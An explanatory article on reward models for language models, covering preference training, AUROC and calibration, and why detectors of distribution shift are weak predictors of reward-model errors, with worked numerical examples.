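# Detecting distribution shift and predicting reward model errors

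## Reward models and the two questions a monitor can ask

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores where human judgement would be too slow or too expensive. People label a limited set of responses, and the reward model then scores far more than people could read. Some of those responses look little like anything the labellers saw, and some get misleading scores. Developers can attach a monitor, which computes a number for each input (the detector score) and flags the input when that number crosses a threshold. A shift detector is a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training distribution, the distribution from which the labelled prompts and responses came. An error predictor is a monitor that flags inputs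 on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Developers often use one kind of monitor hoping that it will also serve as the other, and how well it does so depends on what the reward model learns.

### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks the better one. To turn such labels into scores, developers use a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

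P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a news story. Response A is one accurate sentence and scores 2.0, while response B is a rambling paragraph and scores 0.5. The margin is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a judge would pick A about 82% of the time.

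Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small output layer to an existing language model so that it produces a single score. They then train the whole network to minimise the average loss, −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)), over the labelled pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B. A label that contradicts the scores therefore changes them much more than one that confirms them.

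Only the margin enters the loss, and this has an odd consequence. Add 10 to both scores, giving 12.0 and 10.5, and the margin is still 1.5 and the probability still 0.82. The same holds for any amount s that depends on the prompt x alone:

(r(x, A) + s(x)) − (r(x, B) + s(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that no amount of preference data can determine the constant s(x). A score of 3 for an answer about income tax and a score of 1 for a limerick therefore don't show that the tax answer is better. Two reward models can also differ by ten points on every response and still agree on every preference. Xu and colleagues warn against treating the spread of scores across several reward models as a sign of uncertainty, because the spread may come only from different values of s(x). They instead use a model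 that reads both responses together and outputs the difference in their scores directly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, includes an ensemble whose training loss also penalises the squared sum of a pair's two scores. This pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero and so largely fixes s(x).

### What the scores are for, and why the inputs change

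The simplest use of a reward model is ranking. A developer samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. The more consequential use is in training the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses get higher scores.

Developers don't need a reward model when a simple rule can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as now used mainly for open-ended conversation, and its experiments suggest why. Copies of one small base model were trained on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics with a rule that checked the final answer, and another on chat prompts with a reward model. They scored almost the same on a mathematics test, at 79.8% and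 79.2% respectively. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges responses to open-ended requests, the base model had a win rate of 4.3%, compared with 29.9% for the copy trained with the answer checker and 61.2% for the copy trained with the reward model. A good part of that gap comes from the choice of prompts, since training on the mathematics prompts with the same reward model produced a win rate of only 34.3%.

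A reward model usually stays fixed after training, but the inputs it scores keep changing. New users write in other languages or want help with tasks that nobody anticipated when the labels were collected. The policy also changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses becomes less accurate on new responses as reinforcement learning changes the policy. The scores can keep rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls.

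The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that engineers track the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and examples that combine an unusually high reward with weak independent validation. This advice is sensible, but it mixes signs of two different problems. A change in the score distribution suggests that the inputs have changed, while a high reward that an independent check fails to support suggests that the reward model is wrong.

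### What counts as an error

A single score has no fixed zero, so errors are most naturally defined on pairs. A reward model error is a preference pair on which the reward model scores the worse response at least as high as the better one. *RewardUQ* uses this definition, which counts ties as errors. The definition does not specify how to decide which response is worse. That decision, the reference label, may come from an expert, a majority of annotators, or an answer that can be checked.

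The majority of annotators and an answer key can favour different responses. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins two times in three, but many people feel certain that it makes no difference, so a majority of ordinary annotators might well prefer a response that gives even odds. A reward model that scores the two-in-three answer higher would then be wrong by the majority's label even though it agrees with the answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes more generally that reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

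Reward model benchmarks can test for agreement with human preferences or for accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a test suite with a separate part for each, one with about 16,000 pairs that people labelled by preference and the other with pairs taken from problems with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) chooses accuracy tests over preference tests. Where no answer key exists, the labels limit what a benchmark can measure. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, reports about 80% agreement between human annotators in a double-blind check, and about the same between humans and its automatic labels. At that rate, a reward model that matched one annotator perfectly would still be "wrong" on about 20% of pairs by the other's labels. The check covered only 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so the 80% figure is rough.

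A majority vote also discards how close the vote was. Ten votes to none and six votes to four produce the same label, but a reward model that sides with the four shouldn't be judged as harshly as one that contradicts all ten. Pavlovic (2025) notes in *Understanding Model Calibration* that researchers increasingly keep the vote proportions for this reason.

### AUROC, and why it needs a target

Researchers most often grade a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen negative one. A positive case is whatever the monitor is supposed to find. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

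| Pair | Detector score | Reward model wrong? | Input shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.2 | no | yes |

If the target is error, pairs 1, 2 and 4 are positive. Matching each wrong pair with each right one gives six comparisons, and the wrong pair has the higher detector score in five of them (the exception is pair 4 against pair 3). The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, which looks good. If the target is shift, pairs 2 and 5 are positive. They have the higher score in two of six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than chance. Both calculations use the same detector scores, so readers can't interpret an AUROC unless they know what the monitor is meant to detect.

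The gap occurs in real data too. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text. They used the probability the tagger gave to its chosen label as a detector score, treating low values as a warning. The score reached an AUROC of 0.96 for finding the tagger's errors on newspaper text. It reached 0.80 for telling newspaper text from tweets and only 0.61 for telling it from weblogs, which were unusually close in style to the newspaper.

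Some AUROCs measure something other than the detection of distribution shift or reward model error. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 on 25,600 answers that a policy produced as it changed during training. This figure measures how well the reward itself separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is a good result for the reward, but it cannot be compared with the AUROC of a monitor that detects the reward's errors.

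*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found that some papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class, while others use shifted inputs. If the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed, the AUROC stays the same, but other common measures change. The AUROC also does not account for how rare the positive cases are. For example, if 50 of 1,000 pairs are errors, and a threshold catches 80% of the errors while flagging 10% of the correct pairs, the reviewer receives 40 errors and 95 false alarms.

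### Calibration

A monitor's user may want calibration as well as a good ordering. Probabilities are calibrated when they match actual frequencies. In Pavlovic's example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A reward model's stated probability is the sigmoid of the margin. If the model is calibrated, the reference label should agree with it on about 80% of the pairs where it gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.8.

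Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the data. For example, if a reward model has a confidence of 0.9 on five pairs and 0.6 on another five, and gets three right in each group, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. ECE can depend on the choice of bins, especially in small samples.

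A low ECE guarantees neither accuracy nor any ability to find errors. A reward model that has a confidence of 0.7 on every pair and is right on exactly 70% of them has an ECE of zero. But its confidence is useless for predicting errors, because it is the same for right and wrong pairs, which gives an AUROC for error of 0.5. Conversely, a model can be poorly calibrated while its confidence still helps find errors. Multiplying every margin by three doesn't change the order of the pairs from least to most confident, so the AUROC of any monitor that uses that order stays the same. The probabilities, however, become far more extreme, and the 0.82 of the news summary turns into 0.99. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but imperfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark.

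### Unfamiliar, or wrong?

A monitor can test either whether an input is unlike the training data or whether the reward model is wrong about it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described these as two related problems for classifiers, but much of the later work blurred them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain that most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs gives detecting a classifier's failures as its main purpose, but then tests its methods on whether they can spot inputs from outside the training distribution. In their example, a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears is shown a breed of ape that was missing from its training images, and the answer "ape" would still be correct.

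The same four combinations arise with language models. The table below supposes a reward model whose labelled data consisted of everyday chat in English.

| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A user wants a polite email to decline an invitation. The courteous draft scores above the curt one. | A user asks a common health question. A long, confident answer with a false claim scores above a short, correct one. |
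| **Shifted input** | A user asks in Portuguese for a bread recipe. The complete recipe scores above one that leaves out the yeast. | A user asks for a contract clause under German law. A fluent clause that relies on a repealed statute scores above a valid one. |

A perfect shift detector would flag the whole bottom row, including the bread recipe, which needs no attention, but it would miss the health question. A perfect error predictor would catch the health question because it would flag everything in the right-hand column.

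OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case close to the cell for familiar inputs and wrong scores. It explains why the company's models had begun to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. One cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score outputs with creature words higher than other outputs for the same task. OpenAI gives no reference labels for these comparisons, so nobody can count the errors in the strict sense. Still, a single goblin in a playful answer is hardly an unusual input, and the first warnings came from users who found the models oddly overfamiliar.

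## Being unfamiliar and being wrong are different properties

The false health claim and the Portuguese bread recipe show that familiarity and correctness don't always occur together. They don't show how often this happens, or when one property is a safe proxy for the other. Answering those questions requires definitions of both properties that are precise enough to count cases.

### In-distribution domain and model scope

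Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both properties as sets of inputs. They write about image classifiers, but the definitions carry over to reward models if each input x is a preference pair. Let Ω(x) be the response that the reference label favours, and let f(x) be the response to which the reward model gives the higher score. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

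D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Tied pairs count as errors and lie outside the scope, D_f, because neither response scores higher. A perfect error predictor flags exactly the pairs outside D_f. A perfect shift detector instead flags exactly the pairs outside the in-distribution domain, D_ID, which is the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

Only the definition of the scope includes the reward model f. A developer needs only examples of the training inputs to find out whether a pair is familiar. To find out whether the reward model is wrong about the pair, the developer needs the reward model itself and knowledge of which response is better. Jaeger and colleagues make the same distinction between a "failure label", which depends on the classifier, and an "outlier label", which does not. If a developer retrains the reward model on the same data with a different random seed,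 D_f usually changes but D_ID does not.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, average accuracy ranged from 65.8% for the smallest size to 71.4% for the largest, and the standard deviation among the 25 models of any one size was less than a percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

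In each of these disagreements, the two models' picks form a preference pair. Each model scores its own pick higher, so exactly one of them is wrong according to the reference label. Both models learned from the same labelled data, so the pair is equally familiar to both, and a flag that depends only on that data will be wrong about one of them. Many of the disagreements may concern responses of nearly equal quality, so the number of disagreements is weak evidence of how serious the errors are.

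Some of the differences come from the language model that a developer builds the reward model on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same contrast in their word probabilities before any preference training. The question has no answer key, so neither answer is an error in itself. But any label that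 ranked one word above the other would make one of the two models wrong, and nobody could tell which from the preference data.

Reward models can score the same response differently even when they share a base model. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used the same frozen language model and differed only in their separately trained output layers. The variance of their scores for the same response still averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, and constant offsets between the models did not account for all of it.

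This dependence on the model complicates comparisons between error predictors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a technique that changes how the classifier is trained also changes which inputs the classifier gets wrong, so the technique is tested on a different set of errors. Such a technique could raise its AUROC for predicting errors by making the classifier worse, if some of the added errors were easy to spot. A fair comparison either holds the reward model fixed or counts the extra errors against the technique.

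### Where the in-distribution domain ends

Once the reference labels are fixed, the model scope (the set of inputs the model gets right) has a sharp boundary, but the in-distribution domain does not. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but at no step did the photographs plainly stop resembling the training data. Someone has to choose a cut-off, as they would for a reward model trained on English chat that starts to receive messages half in English and half in Portuguese.

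When the two distributions share some inputs, the text of an input may not show which distribution it came from. A request for a polite email, for example, could come from the training distribution or from next year's users. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the supports of the familiar and shifted distributions overlap. A perfect shift detector is therefore an idealisation, but it is still useful for argument, because if even a perfect detector would find few errors, better detection of shift cannot be the remedy.

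### Two optimal rules

Overlap makes probabilities more natural to work with than sets. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best possible rule for each target, assuming all the distributions involved are known.

For shift, let π be the share of incoming inputs that are familiar, and let p(x|in) and p(x|out) be the densities of familiar and shifted inputs at x. If a false alarm and a miss cost the same, the monitor should flag x when x is more likely to be shifted than familiar. That means π · p(x|in) < (1 − π) · p(x|out), or

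p(x|in) / p(x|out) < (1 − π) / π.

When 80% of inputs are familiar, the density-ratio rule has a threshold of 0.25, so it flags an input that is more than four times as common among shifted inputs as among familiar ones. The rule uses neither labels nor a reward model.

For errors, the best rule is known as Chow's rule. Suppose that sending a pair to a human reviewer costs c, while accepting a wrong judgement costs 1. An ideal judge always picks the label y with the highest probability P(y|x), so the expected cost of accepting its judgement is one minus that probability. Accepting is worthwhile when

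max P(y|x) ≥ 1 − c.

If c is 0.2, the rule accepts pairs on which at least 80% of labels would agree and sends the rest to the reviewer. With only two responses, the more likely label always has a probability of at least one half, so the rule never sends a pair to the reviewer once the penalty for a review reaches half the penalty for an error.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell curves on a line; the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a single number x summarises each pair. Familiar pairs whose first response is better cluster around +2, and those whose second response is better cluster around −2. The two groups are equally large, and each has a standard deviation of 1. At x = 0 the two labels are equally likely, but at x = 0.35 the first response is already better with a probability of about 0.8. With c at 0.2, Chow's rule therefore flags only the pairs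 between about −0.35 and 0.35. Now suppose a fifth of all incoming pairs are shifted and spread evenly between −10 and 10. The density-ratio rule flags only the pairs beyond about 4.35 on either side, where familiar pairs are very rare, so the two rules never flag the same pair.

For instance, a pair at x = 6 is highly unusual, yet a judge who extrapolates the familiar pattern would be almost certain that the first response is better. That certainty is justified only if shifted pairs follow the same pattern, and p(x|in) and p(x|out) contain no information about whether they do. In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, shifted inputs also gather in the gap between the two classes, where both rules flag them. They use this overlap to explain why a classifier's low confidence could be a strong baseline for both tasks.

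Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) proved in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that the best score for rejecting both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors is a weighted sum, r(x) + μ · g(x). Here r(x) is the expected loss on a familiar input, g(x) is the density ratio p(x|out)/p(x|in), and the weight μ depends on the costs or constraints. In a synthetic test, they required each method to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of shifted ones. The error rate among accepted familiar inputs was 15.7% with the density ratio alone and 13.3% with the weighted sum. The expected loss alone could not meet both requirements.

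In their setting, any prediction on a shifted input counts as a mistake, which makes sense when a cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of a frog. It makes less sense for the bread recipe, where one response is better and the reward model may well score it higher. A developer who only wants to catch errors on such pairs should give weight to g(x) only to the extent that unfamiliarity predicts error.

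### Ambiguity is not the chance of error

Chow's rule assumes an ideal judge, and a reward model is not one. It is a fixed network that may prefer the response almost everyone would reject. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, handle this case by defining the chance of error for the classifier actually in use:

Pe(x) = 1 − P(f(x)|x),

where P(f(x)|x) is the true probability of the label that the classifier chose. This chance is never smaller than that of the ideal judge, which measures how ambiguous the input is.

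Suppose 95 of 100 annotators prefer a correct answer about a drug dose to a friendlier answer with the wrong dose. The pair is hardly ambiguous, since an ideal judge would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator only 5% of the time. A reward model that scores the correct answer higher has the same 5% chance of error, while one that scores the friendlier answer higher has a 95% chance. Chow's rule would accept the pair in both cases because the annotators' votes are the same.

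With only two responses, the reward model's chance of error is either the ambiguity or one minus the ambiguity. On a pair that splits the annotators 52 to 48, the reward model's choice hardly changes that chance. On a nearly unanimous pair the choice changes it greatly, so an error predictor has to determine whether the reward model chose the same response as the majority. If the reference label is a majority vote or an answer key, the reward model is either right or wrong about that pair, and the only uncertainty is in the monitor's prediction.

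Researchers can measure ambiguity without a reward model. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts pairs by how far their annotators disagreed before comparing reward models' margins across the groups. Measuring Pe(x) is much harder. Granese and colleagues show that thresholding Pe(x) is the best way to separate right from wrong predictions, but that Pe(x) is unknown in practice and can't in general be learned from the training samples. One substitute uses the classifier's own probabilities. For a reward model, this gives one minus the sigmoid of the absolute margin, which can never exceed one half, so it would be at most 50% in the dosage example, where the true figure is 95%. It could still be useful for ranking pairs if the margins tend to be small where the reward model is wrong.

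### A worked example

Even a perfect shift detector finds few more errors than random flagging if the reward model is only slightly less accurate on shifted pairs than on familiar ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs are shifted, and that the reward model is wrong on 20% of familiar pairs and 25% of shifted ones. It then makes 160 errors on familiar pairs and 50 on shifted pairs, or 210 in all. A detector that flags exactly the 200 shifted pairs catches 50 of these errors, and the model judged the other 150 flagged pairs correctly. Flagging 200 pairs at random would catch 42 errors on average, only eight fewer than the detector.

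The detector has an AUROC of 1 for shift but about 0.52 for errors. Since it gives every pair one of two scores, many comparisons between a wrong pair and a right pair are ties, which count as half a win each. The AUROC for errors therefore equals one half plus half the difference between the share of wrong pairs flagged (50 of 210, or 23.8%) and the share of right pairs flagged (150 of 790, or 19.0%).

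If the inputs and the detector stay the same but the error rates change to 1% on familiar pairs and 90% on shifted ones, there are 8 errors among the familiar pairs and 180 among the shifted pairs. The detector then catches 180 of the 188 errors, 90% of its flags are errors, and its AUROC for errors is about 0.97.

In general, let s be the share of shifted pairs, e_in and e_out the error rates on familiar and shifted pairs, and e the overall error rate, (1 − s) · e_in + s · e_out. A perfect shift detector then has

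AUROC for errors = 1/2 + s(1 − s)(e_out − e_in) / (2e(1 − e)).

This reaches 1 only if e_in is 0 and e_out is 1, so the two targets coincide only when the reward model is nearly always right inside the in-distribution domain and nearly always wrong outside it. When shift is rare, the error rate inside the domain has to be very low. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were shifted, an error rate of 1% on familiar pairs would produce about 10 errors, while a rate of 90% on shifted pairs would produce 9, and the detector would miss more than half of all the errors.

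A reward model is also unlikely to be wrong on nearly every unfamiliar preference pair. A classifier that must choose between cat and dog is wrong about every frog, but one response in a preference pair is normally better, and random guessing would pick it half the time. An error rate of 90% would require systematically reversed preferences. If the model made 1% errors on familiar pairs and guessed on shifted ones, the AUROC for detecting errors would still be as high as 0.91, but the model would have ranked half of the flagged pairs correctly.

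Measured error rates are much closer to the first version of the example. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, and the model was wrong 27.7% of the time. Translating the prompts into French, Spanish and German raised the error rate to 29.7%, translating the responses raised it to 34.3%, and translating both raised it to 35.6%.

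Errors can be rarer on shifted pairs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes a reward model trained jointly on preferences and text generation. It was wrong on 26.8% of held-out pairs from its own training dataset, but on only 20.2% of pairs from HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different prompts and responses. This may be because the better response is easier to recognise in the HHH-Alignment pairs. The table applies these error rates to the same mix of 800 familiar and 200 shifted pairs.

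| Source of the error rates | Errors on familiar pairs | Errors on shifted pairs | Errors caught by a perfect shift detector | Flags that are errors | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: small gap | 20% | 25% | 50 of 210 | 25% | 0.52 |
| Invented: guessing outside | 1% | 50% | 100 of 108 | 50% | 0.91 |
| Invented: reversed outside | 1% | 90% | 180 of 188 | 90% | 0.97 |
| LeVine and colleagues, prompts and responses translated | 27.7% | 35.6% | 71 of 293 | 36% | 0.53 |
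| *Regularizing Hidden States*, HHH-Alignment | 26.8% | 20.2% | 40 of 255 | 20% | 0.47 |

In the last row the developer would do better to flag pairs at random.

### Shift detection as a stand-in for error prediction

Shift detection has an obvious attraction, which is that it requires no new judgements about which response is better. LeVine and colleagues present their shift detector as a way to identify when a reward model can't judge responses reliably. Guérin and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning to a belief that what a network knows is equivalent to the information in its training data. To get from "this pair is shifted" to "the reward model is wrong about this pair", and from "familiar" to "right", the argument needs four premises:

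- The reward model is right about familiar pairs.
- The reward model is wrong about shifted pairs.
- There is a definite line between familiar and shifted pairs.
- The detector score tracks that line.

The confident health answer with a false claim is a counterexample to the premise that a reward model judges familiar pairs correctly. So is the first version of the worked example, in which 160 of the 210 errors are on familiar pairs. These errors are the dangerous ones, because a monitor that accepts such pairs may lead the developer to trust the scores too much. The disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues found are also evidence against the premise, since if two reward models with the same training data disagree about a familiar pair, at least one of them is wrong.

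The bread recipe breaks the premise about shifted pairs, as do the 150 shifted pairs in the worked example that the reward model gets right. Flagging such pairs wastes review or leaves good scores unused. Treating all shifted pairs alike also hides large differences among them. *Regularizing Hidden States* counts every part of RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, as shifted. Its baseline reward model was wrong on 4.5% of the ordinary chat pairs and on 62% of a harder set of chat pairs. A detector that flagged both sets equally would not show that the harder set needs far more attention. The stand-in works well in the version with error rates of 1% and 90% because that version approximately satisfies both premises.

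The brightened photographs and any overlap between the two distributions undermine the idea of a definite line. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detector scores often measure something other than shift. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on distances within the network separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They also warn against treating uncertainty about the label as uncertainty about where the input came from, since a familiar input can be ambiguous and a classifier can be confidently wrong about a shifted one. A score based on label uncertainty might be a mediocre shift detector but a better error predictor, so failing to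 measure shift doesn't always make a score less useful to a developer looking for errors.

Granese and colleagues make a weaker assumption that is easier to defend, which is only that a classifier is more likely to be right about familiar inputs than about others. This holds for the translated summaries, but it guarantees only an AUROC above 0.5, and the HHH-Alignment result shows that even this weaker assumption can fail.

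*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes redefining "in-distribution" to mean the images on which the model's prediction meets human expectations. The model is then right on familiar inputs by definition, and the argument holds. But this new in-distribution domain is the same as the model scope, and a developer can't identify it by comparing new inputs with the training data alone.

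## Covariate shift and semantic shift in reward model inputs

Whether an unfamiliar input misleads a reward model depends on how it differs from the training data. A reward model trained on everyday English chat might be given a Portuguese request for a bread recipe or a request for a contract clause under German law. If the model can process Portuguese, it can score the recipes using what it learned from English ones, but its training labels don't distinguish a valid clause from one that relies on a repealed statute. Image classification researchers call the first kind of change covariate shift and the second semantic shift. Their definitions rely on classes, which reward models don't have, so the distinction has to be adapted.

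### The two kinds of shift in classification

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but still belong to classes the classifier learned. Li and colleagues give the examples of noisy images, cartoons in place of photographs, and typed characters in place of handwritten ones. Jaeger and colleagues also list images from a different medical scanner and animals of an unseen breed. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane.

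In symbols, let p(x) be the distribution of inputs and P(y|x) the probability of label y for input x. Covariate shift means

p_new(x) ≠ p_train(x), while P_new(y|x) = P_train(y|x).

If the training data covers the new inputs even sparsely, a developer can correct for the shift by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble them. Outside the support of the training distribution, P_train(y|x) is undefined, so the labelled data cannot be used to test the assumption that P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if all the training pairs are in English, the claim that French pairs follow the same rule has to be based on knowledge of French and of what makes a response good.

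Researchers also divide semantic shift into near and far. For a classifier of apes and bears, Jaeger and colleagues count a meerkat as near and a photograph of a house number as far. They object to the word "near" because many covariate shifts are even nearer. They also criticize researchers for testing methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs only on new classes. This makes shift detectors look better than they are, because a classifier gets every new-class input wrong.

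### A working translation for reward models

A preference label records only which of two responses is better. Any sensible pair fits one of the two possible labels, so semantic shift can't mean that inputs belong to a new class. It can reasonably be defined as the arrival of inputs that require a kind of judgement that the training labels don't cover. Covariate shift would then be a change in how often inputs occur or how they look, while the rule that makes one response better stays the same.

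These definitions can be applied using a hypothetical careful reader who understands the prompt and both responses but has learned what "better" means only from the training pairs. The shift is covariate if this reader could pick the better response and semantic if not. The reward model may misjudge pairs the reader would get right, but it may also correctly judge pairs the reader could not, because its base language model learned a great deal before it was trained on any labels.

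Changing the language of a prompt usually doesn't change which responses are good. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) relies on this when it proposes using a reward model from one language to train a policy in another, assuming that a good English response is still good in Spanish. The assumption is safe for a bread recipe but less safe for an email declining an invitation, because a tone that is courteous in English may be too blunt in Japanese, and English labels contain no information about how the tone comes across in Japanese.

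A familiar task in a new format also counts as covariate shift, but it can still cause many reward model errors. Suppose that every correct solution in the training data puts its final answer in a box and no incorrect one does. The labels then fit two rules equally well, "correct is better" and "boxed is better", and the rules disagree only when the format changes. A careful reader knows from common sense that the annotators meant the first rule, but a reward model may have learned the second.

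The test gives the opposite result for a proof in a field where no annotator could check the steps. Labels for such proofs would mostly reflect what the annotators could see, such as a clear layout or a confident tone. The shift is not covariate, because the labels did not show how to tell a valid step from an invalid one in this field. The rule "the valid proof is better" still holds, but it is too broad to use in the test, since rules that broad would make nearly every shift covariate. A specialist or a proof-checking program can still supply a reference label, so the reward model can still be wrong about the pair.

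Neither covariate shift nor semantic shift describes a response so garbled that its label no longer holds. If a program replaces most of the words in two summaries with random ones, neither summary is better, so the pair has no correct label to measure errors against. A shift detector should flag the pair even though there is no reward model error to predict.

The kind of shift does not depend on how unusual an input looks. The request for a German contract clause may be in ordinary English and look much like the training data, while the Portuguese recipe shares almost no words with it. A detector that measures resemblance to the training data could easily rank the recipe as more suspicious.

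### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

Prompts and responses can shift separately. New users mostly change the prompts, and a new policy changes the responses. An unusual prompt that adds the same amount to both responses' scores leaves the margin between them unchanged. The effects of a shift in the responses are less likely to cancel out, since each score depends on the wording of its own response. The margin is most vulnerable when only one response in a pair has shifted. If one answer is in Hindi and the other in English, any bonus the reward model gives Hindi changes the margin by the full amount.

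LeVine and colleagues used machine translation to separate the effects of shifted prompts from those of shifted responses, keeping the original labels. They tested one reward model, which the open-source project OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa. It judged summaries from its training domain, with the source texts as prompts. The figures below for translated text are averages over French, Spanish and German. The last column shows how well their shift detector separated the translated pairs from the English ones.

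| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | n/a |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy by 5.9 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the language, while translating the prompts reduced it by about 2 points in each language. If the reward model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 87% on the English pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated summaries. On this estimate, translating the prompts lowered confidence by nearly 6 points and accuracy by about 2, while translating the summaries lowered confidence by about 1 point and accuracy by almost 7.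 A developer who treated a drop in confidence as a warning would therefore have been alerted mainly to the translated prompts, even though the model made more errors on the translated summaries.

To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with increasing probability. At 25%, for example, "fixed" became "trombidiid" in a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed. Small changes to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, making the reward model more overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence also fell sharply, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. Results for the translated pairs were roughly like those for pairs with 15% of words changed, a level at which the model was overconfident.

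Good calibration on heavily altered text is weak evidence that a reward model is good. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may no longer hold for such text, and if the labels are effectively random, a model can be well calibrated just by giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

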